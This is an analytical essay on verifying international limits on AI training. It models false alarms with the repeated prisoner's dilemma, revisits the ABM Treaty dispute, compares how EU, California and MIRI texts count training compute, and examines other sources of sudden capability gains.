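Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, say a month, each country either holds back or races. Each gets C if both hold back and D if both race. If one races secretly while the other holds back, the one that races gets T and the other gets less than D. T is larger than C, and C is larger than D, so in a single period a country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the game continues, a country may hold back to keep the later benefits of cooperation. The discount factor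 d measures how much it cares about those benefits, with a payoff next period worth d times the same payoff now.

Both countries see the same flags. Let a be the false-alarm rate, defined here as the probability of at least one flag in a period when both comply, and let b be the probability of at least one flag in a period when either country cheats. Under the harshest rule, any flag ends cooperation permanently.

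To find out when restraint pays, let G be the value of being in the agreement, over and above the value of racing forever. A period of restraint adds C − D, and the agreement survives into the next period with probability 1 − a, so

G = (C − D) + d(1 − a)G, which gives G = (C − D) / (1 − d(1 − a))

A country that cheats for one period gains T − C immediately. It also raises the chance of a flag from a to b, so it can expect to lose d(b − a)G. Restraint therefore pays if

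T − C ≤ d(b − a)(C − D) / (1 − d(1 − a))

If cheating once doesn't pay, cheating repeatedly doesn't either.

If C = 3, D = 1, T = 5, d = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the gain from cheating, on the left, is 2. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the right side is 0.99 / 0.145, or about 6.8, and restraint holds comfortably. With a rate of 0.3, it is 0.54 / 0.37, or about 1.5, and both countries are better off cheating. Cheating becomes the better choice above a rate of about 0.24. More false alarms mean that honesty offers less protection from punishment, and that the agreement is worth less because it will probably end soon. The gain from cheating and the chance of detecting it stay the same.

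Even if neither side cheats, false alarms eventually end the agreement. If a is the chance per period of a false alarm that ends the agreement, and L is the agreement's average life in periods, then L = 1 + (1 − a)L, so L = 1/a. At a rate of 0.05, the agreement lasts 20 periods on average, and about half of such agreements end by the fourteenth. Covering more sites shortens the agreement's average life. If it covers 20 sites, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm per period, it lasts about five and a half periods on average.

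Oddly, this rule requires both countries to end the agreement after a flag even if they know that neither has a reason to cheat and that the flag is therefore almost certainly false. The threat of ending the agreement wouldn't deter cheating if both countries would always waive it.

### Racing for a while, then stopping

The punishment can be temporary. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled a cartel whose members can see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may result from a member secretly overproducing or from weak demand. The firms respond to a low price by competing for a fixed number of periods, then go back to restricting output.

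In the example with a false-alarm rate of 0.05, three periods of racing after each flag are enough. The right side of the condition falls from 6.8 to 2.4, which is still above 2. With two periods of racing it would be 1.7, which is too low. With three, the countries spend on average 20 of every 23 periods in restraint, and the agreement's value over racing rises from 13.8 to 17.8, compared with 20 without false alarms.

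A shorter punishment deters cheating by a smaller margin. If T rose from 5 to 6, three periods of punishment would no longer deter cheating, while permanent punishment still would. A short punishment also can't sustain an agreement that permanent punishment can't, as with the false-alarm rate of 0.3. And unlike a cartel, which can return to its old price, countries that have raced for three months can't undo what they learned, so they would resume restraint with more capable AI than before.

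### Generosity and contrition

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. He used the payoffs given above, with 0 for a player who cooperated while the other defected. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move.

Tit for tat punishes a defection only once, but if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they go on taking turns. Each player's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5 per move. Another accident may restore cooperation or lead both to defect. Over a long enough game, the four combinations of moves become equally common and the average payoff is 2.25, however rare the accidents are.

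In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the 63 surviving programs from that tournament. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the runs without errors. When the researchers flipped 1 percent of moves at random, it lost first place, and the average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 percent. As they say, this test is a little unfair, because many of the programmers would have allowed for errors if the rules had included them.

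One remedy is generosity, or letting some defections go unpunished. Another is contrition, in which a player who defects by accident accepts the other's retaliation and doesn't hit back. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared the two using tournaments, mathematical analysis, and simulations in which successful strategies spread. Generous tit for tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors, but contrite tit for tat did even better against those that had, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. A third strategy, Pavlov, which changes its move after a low payoff, was not robust.

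These results depend on the opponents. In Knight and colleagues' tournament with errors, the winner cooperated 61 percent of the time, slightly less than the average program. Programs that cooperated less than their opponents tended to do better.

In the two-country example, generosity makes the agreement last longer but weakens deterrence. Suppose each flag has only a one-in-four chance, decided by lottery, of ending the agreement for good. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the agreement's average life rises from 20 periods to 80. A cheater's chance of punishment falls from 60 percent to 15 percent, and the right side of the condition falls from 6.8 to 2.2, which is just enough to deter cheating. Responding to one flag in five would not be enough. *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021) describes the same tradeoff, in which the most forgiving strategies generally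 do best when there are errors but are also easier to exploit.

Contrition is less useful against false alarms than against the errors Wu and Axelrod studied. Those errors are slips in carrying out a choice, so the player who slipped knows about it. If a company accidentally let a training run exceed the limit, its government could admit this and accept a penalty. But after a false alarm, the accused government has nothing to admit. It sees the punishment as unprovoked, so it would retaliate even if it were following a contrite strategy.

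Contrition may also be too weak to deter a deliberate cheater. Suppose the penalty is to hold back for one period while the other country races, a loss of 3. A cheater has a 60 percent chance of facing this penalty one period later, so its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.9 × 3, or 1.62. The gain from cheating is 2, which is more than that loss, so the penalty would have to last longer than one period to deter cheating.

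### Ignoring small signs

The political scientist George Downs and the statistician David Rocke studied arms races in which each state sees the other's behavior imperfectly. One response they considered is to tolerate small apparent violations and react only to large ones, much as the negotiators of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowed for slight breaches.

The table shows the effect of raising the alarm threshold. The first three rows use the error rates from the data center example, now treated as rates per period. The last two rows use invented rates that continue the pattern. As before, any flag ends the agreement permanently.

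| Breaches flagged | False-alarm rate per period | Largest gain from cheating that is deterred | Average life if nobody cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 30% | 3.3 | 3.3 periods |
| 90% | 10% | 7.6 | 10 periods |
| 60% | 1% | 9.7 | 100 periods |
| 20% | 0.1% | 3.6 | 1,000 periods |
| 10% | 0.01% | 1.8 | 10,000 periods |

Up to a point, a more tolerant test deters cheating better. It catches fewer cheaters, but a country that is caught loses an agreement that would have lasted longer. Beyond that point, the chance of being caught is too small to deter cheating. In the last row, the agreement would last 10,000 periods if nobody cheated, but a country would gain 2 by cheating, so both countries would cheat.

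A single detection rate also doesn't account for a cheater who chooses the size of the breach to stay just under the threshold. Tolerance is fairly safe if small breaches bring small gains, but not if those gains add up to a large advantage.

### Waiting for enough evidence

An agreement that ends at the first flag will eventually end if the false-alarm rate per period is fixed, however small it is. A statistical test that adds up evidence over time can avoid this. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study players who agree to randomize their moves in certain proportions. Each player can see the others' moves but not the probabilities behind them, so an unusual run of moves may be cheating or luck. The players keep testing the record and switch permanently to punishment once the evidence of cheating is strong enough.

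A simple version of such a test multiplies the likelihood ratios of everything observed so far. If nobody cheats, the chance that this score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even in an endless game. With b = 0.6 and a = 0.05, a flag multiplies the score by 12 and a clean period multiplies it by about 0.42. If punishment starts at a score of 20, it therefore takes flags in both of the first two periods to trigger it that early.

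The test catches cheaters more slowly. A country that cheats from the first period would push the score past 20 after about 3.7 periods on average. If it complies for 20 periods before cheating, its good record lowers the score so much that detection takes about 16 periods. Capitaine and colleagues' continuous test controls false punishment over the whole game, but their proof covers only cheaters who behave the same way throughout.

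Their second method divides the game into blocks and tests each one separately. It works against any pattern of cheating, but false alarms can again accumulate. If each block has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the agreement lasts 100 blocks on average.

Players must also be more patient when detection is slow. With the payoffs above and a 5 percent chance of ever punishing wrongly, the continuous test meets the condition Capitaine and colleagues derive if it catches cheaters within about six periods on average.

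### If one missed breach could decide the race

All these remedies assume that a country can miss a breach and still respond later. That may not be true of AI. Suppose a breach that escapes detection wins the race outright and gives the cheater 5 in every later period. From the next period on, that is worth 50, compared with 10 for racing forever. Cheating is then worth

5 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10) = 28.4

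Without false alarms, staying in the agreement is worth 30, which is just enough to keep both countries from cheating. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05, it is worth only 23.8, so both cheat. If a missed breach is decisive, monitors would have to catch 73 percent of breaches to prevent this, rather than 21 percent, and responding to only one flag in four would be disastrous.

Fear of a decisive breach also lowers the threshold for acting, and the extra false alarms make cheating more tempting for both sides.

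Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simpler model for agreements verified by tamper-resistant devices on AI chips. Mutual restraint is worth 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. Restraint is stable if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × cheater's chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a party would need at least a 74 percent chance of winning to be tempted to cheat. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection would make such good odds very unlikely, though they note that the result is sensitive to the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, the required chance drops to 56 percent.

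In this model, any detected violation ends the agreement, but there are no false alarms. Suppose we add a 30 percent chance that a false alarm starts a race, which each side is equally likely to win. The value of restraint then falls to about 0.90, and cheating becomes worthwhile at a 67 percent chance of winning instead of 74 percent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that real states would face a range of suspicious acts, and that how they handle unclear cases may largely determine whether an agreement lasts.

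### A pause that gets harder to police

The time available to respond may also shrink during the agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI systems, so the visible gap between them stays the same, but their stocks of computing power keep doubling every six months. A secret program that starts later therefore has more computing power and catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to reach the paused leader if it started cheating at once, 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause, and 5.7 months after two years.

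In Gan's game, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, a race 1.0, and an unanswered secret advance 3.2. If monitors would make m findings per month about a cheater, and the victim has w months to respond, the cheater escapes with probability e^(−mw). Restraint pays if

(3.2 − 1.0) × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

which means that mw must be at least 0.383. Monitors therefore need only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. Deterrence at that level doesn't offer much protection if a country cheats anyway, because the attempt would succeed 68 percent of the time.

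Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. Each gains only 1.5 from restraint, so neither will accept an m above 0.056. With m that low, the response window must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that the monitoring needed to deter cheating would reduce each country's payoff by more than it gains from restraint.

Gan describes the date as a result of chosen inputs, not a forecast. The table shows how far the date moves when one assumption changes.

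| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |
| Leader's secret program also speeds up as computing power grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive | 12.4 |
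| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |

The window shrinks because computing power grows. The date depends mostly on monitoring costs, how fast computing power grows, how alike the countries are, and what they think is at stake. No data support the payoffs, which also assume lower risks than the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the model, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. With that scenario's risks, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond isn't credible.

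The most debatable assumption is that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, an overtaken leader that waits until the pause ends still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. If reaching that level first is what matters, the follower's breach isn't decisive. The example works only if even a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because a country could use it against its rival.

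In the model, monitors report only real breaches, and every report is public. Gan says that false findings could make cooperation harder, but doesn't calculate by how much. As a rough estimate, a 10 percent chance that a false finding ends the pause and restarts the race would reduce the gain from restraint from 1.5 to 1.35. If false findings hurt only countries that comply, the critical window lengthens to 9.8 months, and cooperation can no longer be supported from about month 8. If they are just as likely to stop a cheater, that point comes at about month 16.

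Checking whether a finding is true also takes time. In Gan's example, the leader can restart its program immediately, and cooperation is supportable until month 18.9. If restarting took one month, that date would move to month 14.8, and if it took two, to month 10.9. A month of consultation and inspection before responding would have the same effect, so each month of checking in this example shortens the period of supportable cooperation by about four months.

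## When is the quarrel about what the rule means?

Inspections can't settle a dispute about what an agreement's wording means. The United States and the Soviet Union had such a dispute over the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the treaty that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated.

### Lasers in orbit

The treaty let each country keep a small missile defense with fixed, land-based launchers. In Article V, as printed in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, each promised "not to develop, test, or deploy ABM systems or components which are sea-based", and the ban also covered air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. Agreed Statement D, one of several statements the negotiators attached, dealt with future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, that could replace interceptor missiles, launchers or radars. If anyone created them, "specific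 limitations on such systems and their components would be subject to discussion", according to the same excerpts.

Through the 1970s, American officials generally took Article V of the ABM Treaty to cover a laser in orbit. According to Harbour's *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, National Security Advisor Robert McFarlane said on television on October 6, 1985, that the treaty permitted the development and testing of defenses based on "new physical concepts". This reading would have given more freedom to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's program to build a defense against ballistic missiles, partly in space.

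Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test space-based lasers. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Sofaer thought this limited the term to the technology of 1972. On that reading, a space-based laser falls under Statement D rather than Article V, and Statement D restricts deployment without mentioning development or testing. Sofaer argued that Statement D would have been unnecessary if Article V already banned such lasers. He also argued that Soviet negotiators had resisted American attempts to restrict unknown future systems, and that a promise the Soviet Union had never made couldn't bind the United States.

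Defenders of the older reading, known as the narrow one because it permits less, argued that the negotiators needed Statement D because the treaty allowed some fixed land-based defenses, and without the statement a country could have added a fixed land-based laser. The word "currently" also suggests that the components could change while the definition stayed the same. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, and John Rhinelander, its legal adviser, rejected Sofaer's reading. Paul Nitze, another delegate, came to support it.

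Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the classified negotiating record and attacked the new reading in a series of speeches in March 1987. One of his main arguments, a constitutional one, was that a later president could not substitute another meaning, because the Nixon administration had told senators in 1972 that the treaty banned testing space-based systems of any kind and they had approved it on that understanding. Nunn conceded that the negotiating record was ambiguous in places but thought it supported the narrow reading overall. In a study for Congress that May, Sofaer made a more modest claim than McFarlane's, writing that the treaty's language "is ambiguous and permits more than one plausible interpretation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*.

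The Soviet government immediately rejected the new reading, saying that Article V covered every space-based system, whatever the technology. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev went further and asked both countries to confine tests of space-based weapons to laboratories for ten years. The Soviet Union wanted to stop the American program, so what its officials said in 1985 is weak evidence of what their predecessors agreed to in 1972. Statements by American officials who wanted the program to go ahead are weak evidence for the same reason.

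The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which supported the broad reading, argued that the narrow one barred the United States from testing space-based "kinetic kill vehicles", which destroy a missile by hitting it, under real conditions in space. Suppose the United States had held such a test and invited Soviet scientists to measure everything. The two governments could have agreed on every fact and still disagreed about whether the test was a breach. Whether a Soviet charge of cheating was a false alarm would have depended only on which reading was correct.

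Even the broad reading might not have permitted that test. In about February 1987, Sofaer warned in an internal memo, *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State (Sofaer)*, that many of the planned tests would be lawful only if the government could establish that kill vehicles were not "missiles". The treaty also did not define a "component" of a system based on new principles. Sixteen months after McFarlane's announcement, Sofaer still considered the legal work incomplete.

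The United States never carried out a test that depended on the broad reading. After allies and members of Congress objected in October 1985, the administration said it would keep to the narrow reading as a matter of policy. From late 1987, Congress withheld money for tests that went beyond it. In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev promised to observe the treaty as signed in 1972, without settling what it meant. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in July 1993.

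The negotiators had avoided a similar dispute over mobile land-based systems. In a January 1972 statement that FAS reproduces, the American delegation repeated its view of what a ban on developing them would rule out and asked whether the Soviet delegation agreed. In April the Soviet delegation said it did. The published understandings contain no equally clear exchange about lasers in orbit.

### Which computation belongs to a training run?

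Somebody has to decide which operations count toward a limit on training computation, even though a numerical limit seems more precise than a ban on "components". Developers now build a frontier model in many stages, which complicates that decision. Two laws and one draft treaty define the count in enough detail to compare.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These rules became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope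 of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the FLOP. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed California among three states with frontier AI laws.

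Neither law forbids anyone to train a large model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, and require monitoring of any run above 10^22 FLOP. No government has adopted the treaty.

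**Pretraining** is the long first run in which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. It counts under all three texts. The Commission treats the start of the "large pre-training run" as the start of a model's life, so small experimental runs before that generally don't count.

**Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If each round counted as a new run, the compute total would restart at zero each time. The Commission prevents this by treating a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and SB 53 adds later fine-tuning to the original run. The company in the opening section's example, with runs of 8 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP on one model, would therefore be over California's threshold. In the MIRI draft, the lower limit applies to each run of further training. Unless another article adds successive runs together,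 a developer could do twenty runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model, for a total of 1.8 × 10^24.

In **reinforcement learning**, the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems. A program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful ones more likely. All three texts cover reinforcement learning, but a developer could argue that only the adjustments are training. Much of the computation may go into producing the attempts, which is inference. The Commission generally counts all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, which would include the attempts, but it excludes the training of reward models, the separate models that some developers use for scoring.

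**Synthetic data** is training material that a model has produced. The Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards, so if a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. It doesn't count the computation behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public data. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes parameters, which generating text doesn't do.

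**Distillation** raises the question of whether the computation spent on a teacher model counts toward its student's total. The Commission says it does not, although running the teacher to produce private data apparently counts as making synthetic data. A student trained with 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore stay below the EU threshold even if its teacher took ten times as much. The exclusion has a reasonable purpose, because one teacher may train hundreds of students and its computation would otherwise be counted for each of them. Under a slowdown agreement, though, it would let companies keep distilling new models from a large one trained before the limit took effect.

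**Abandoned runs** are common because training sometimes goes wrong. Suppose a company uses 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP on a run, discards the result, and uses 0.7 × 10^25 on a second attempt. Under the EU guidelines, the company need not count the first run if its only benefit was what the engineers learned from it. It must count both if the second run started from the first one's parameters. SB 53 covers a developer once it begins training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, even if it later gives up. The MIRI draft counts large-scale searches for good training settings, which may consist almost entirely of runs that nobody keeps.

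**Split work** may involve several sites or companies. Splitting a run among sites doesn't change its total under the EU's formula, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilization. The MIRI draft also requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility, and it counts chips that work together over a network as one group wherever they are. Sixteen H100s at half their peak speed would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a single small group poses little danger.

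Many small groups of chips working together could break a limit on AI training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a state trying to evade a limit would spread a training run over many small or medium-sized groups. MIRI's *Summary* of their work points out that monitoring only large data centers would encourage this. The problem is detection, since the definition already makes such a run illegal.

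The EU's definitions leave a gap when companies split the work of training a model. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as a way to spare most companies that adapt models. Suppose company A trains a model with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and company B, acting independently, adds 0.29 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, but A's own model was below the threshold and B's share is just under a third of A's. On this test, neither company has to treat the finished model as a systemic risk, although A would have to if it had done all the training itself.

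### One model, five totals

Suppose a treaty forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company uses 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 0.3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 0.2 × 10^25 to produce private synthetic data with another model. Inspectors have confirmed all three figures. For the second row of the table, suppose also that two-thirds of the reinforcement learning compute went into generating attempts and one-third into adjusting parameters.

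| What counts | Total (× 10^25 FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.8 | Complies |
| Pretraining and the adjustments in reinforcement learning | 0.9 | Complies |
| Pretraining and synthetic data | 1.0 | Complies, because the limit forbids only *more than* 10^25 |
| Pretraining and all reinforcement learning | 1.1 | Breach |
| Everything | 1.3 | Breach |

The EU's method gives 1.3, or 1.1 if the company publishes its synthetic data. California's wording gives at least 1.1 but doesn't settle whether the synthetic data counts. Under the MIRI draft's definitions, the pretraining and the reinforcement learning are separate runs, each below 10^25. But the draft's limit on further training is a tenth of its main limit. If this treaty copied that ratio, the reinforcement learning alone would be three times the limit on further training.

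The company's own count may also be inaccurate. The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgment, it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. If the true total is 1.3 × 10^25, a report of 1.0 × 10^25 is just inside that margin and isn't above the threshold. This tolerance makes sense in a law that asks companies to estimate before training is finished, but in a treaty between rivals it would let a company exceed the limit by up to 30 percent without reporting anything that looked wrong.

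Even the unit of computation needs a definition, because chips can do low-precision arithmetic faster than high-precision arithmetic. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The MIRI draft uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. For a run that uses 32-bit arithmetic, the MIRI draft's method could give a higher total than the Commission's.

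Both governments could be sincere. One might take "training" to mean pretraining because its companies spend most of their computation on that, while the other might include reinforcement learning because its companies rely on it more. But a government can also come up with a new reading when it needs one, as the Reagan administration did with the ABM Treaty thirteen years after it was signed.

### Precise lines and broad ones

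A precise rule would prevent the argument over the 1.3 × 10^25 model, but it would also make the limit easier to avoid. If only pretraining counted, a company could do 0.99 × 10^25 of pretraining and move the rest of its effort into reinforcement learning and synthetic data, neither of which would be limited. The MIRI draft's commentary similarly says that banning only machine learning might encourage researchers to find another route to superintelligence. The draft therefore defines AI very broadly, though the commentary says the definition may be too broad and needs refining to exclude things like spellcheckers.

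A fixed number can also become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. A treaty limit would be harder to change, because each country could veto a new number and one would usually benefit from the old one.

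Broad wording deals with new methods better. "All compute that contributed to the model's capabilities" would cover a training technique not yet invented, but it might also cover a failed experiment that taught an engineer something useful, or a chatbot conversation that gave her an idea. The Commission can publish and revise exceptions, and the companies can go to court. But two rival governments would have to agree on each exception, probably after one had already accused the other.

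The United States and Russia tried to combine the two approaches in the 1990s, when they negotiated over defenses against shorter-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty didn't limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes the resulting agreement, which never entered into force. It would have exempted interceptors slower than 3 kilometers a second if neither country tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometers a second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometers. The two sides couldn't agree on faster interceptors, which were more contentious, so each country would still have decided for itself whether its systems complied.

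For AI, a detailed list seems better than a general phrase, provided that it leaves no large activity uncounted. Companies will exploit a gap in either case, but with a list both governments can see the gap and estimate how much it matters. Broad wording may bring down an agreement that nobody meant to break. The list should cover at least reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, because a company can spend as much on these as on pretraining. Setting the limit well below the level that worries the two governments would also help. If they think the danger starts at 10^26 FLOP, the difference between 0.8 and 1.3 × 10^25 isn't worth a crisis. (A limit on what models can do would avoid this counting but would bring measurement problems of its own.)

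Outsiders also have to be able to check the count. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer could verify them. Pretraining on a large cluster is probably the easiest item for outsiders to check. Private synthetic data is among the hardest, because generating it is the same as ordinary inference until someone trains on it.

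A treaty could require companies to declare each item separately before training starts, instead of a single total. The company in the example would then report 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and the two governments would learn that they disagreed about the rule while the company could still shrink the run.

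## What besides a secret training run can make an AI system suddenly better?

Suppose two countries have agreed on exactly which operations count toward a limit of 10^26 FLOP per training run. A company in one of them releases a model that is much better than anyone expected. The company has declared no run above the limit, and satellites have found no new data center. Officials in the other country might still suspect a hidden run, because developers have often made models better by using more computation to train them.

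A jump of this kind happened in November 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its November 11 newsletter reported that Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored a record 174 and beaten the earlier trend. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equaled about four months of ordinary progress. No agreement limited Anthropic's training, but if one had, a rival government would have wanted an explanation.

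### What the suspicion assumes

To get from a score to a hidden run, an analyst needs a rule that links capability to computation. A simple one is

score = a + b × log(C × E)

C is the training computation, E is the developer's efficiency (how much it gets out of each FLOP), a and b are constants, and the logarithm is to base 10. If b is 10, a jump of ten points could come from ten times the computation, ten times the efficiency, or a little over three times as much of each. An analyst who infers a hidden run assumes that E hardly changed. Epoch AI separates the two by combining scores with data on how much computation went into each model, but a cheater would hide that data.

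Outsiders' estimates of C can be far off even when nobody is cheating. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 low-precision operations for the Claude Opus 4 series, and now puts the chip time at about half. Nesov thinks several of those models were probably below 10^26. If so, a government that enforced a 10^26 limit and trusted the first guess would have wrongly accused Anthropic of using three times the limit. But the strongest models may not be among the "most" that McCandlish described, so the disclosure doesn't show that Fable 5.2 stayed below 10^26.

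Spending is also a poor guide to the size of a training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and this spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That money pays for experiments and for answering customers' queries as well as for training.

### Better algorithms and data

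A developer can get more out of each FLOP with a better training method or with better data, for example by filtering out junk. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the two effects separately by training small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data cut the computation needed for a given result 12-fold, and improvements in recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold, which is nearly a doubling every year.

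The figure may not apply to frontier models, which take millions of times more computation. Some methods help little or even hurt in small runs but help more as runs grow (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Public recipes also leave out companies' private methods.

Work of this kind should leave evidence of many small experiments. Rivals should also catch up fairly soon, because researchers publish, talk and change jobs. On November 17, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Similar gains by two competitors within about a week are easier to explain by methods or chips that became available across the industry than by one company's secret run.

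Better algorithms could defeat the purpose of a limit on computation without breaching it, though an agreement could also restrict research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) summarizes an essay in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that a developer with unrestricted research might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

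Reinforcement learning can make a pretrained model much better at solving problems. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) shows how much by comparing capability with pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. The table gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (机器之心 and Faisal, 2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, which doesn't match Epoch's own numbers.

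| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The o3 model scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. The scores of three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise rose from 130 to 140.5 while their loss stayed at 0.279. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best index score grew nearly twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can't explain all of the improvement, though, because o1 and o3 also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more inference.

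Gains from reinforcement learning should be largest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and small in the recall of obscure facts. However, most definitions count reinforcement learning toward a compute threshold, so a company that secretly did enough of it to cross the threshold would have carried out a hidden training run.

### More computation per answer, and better tools

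A developer can raise a model's score without changing its parameters by having it reason for longer. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a crude method for this in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*. Whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, their software added the word "Wait", and the model continued. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 percent, but the competition had only 30 questions, so the gain was two correct answers.

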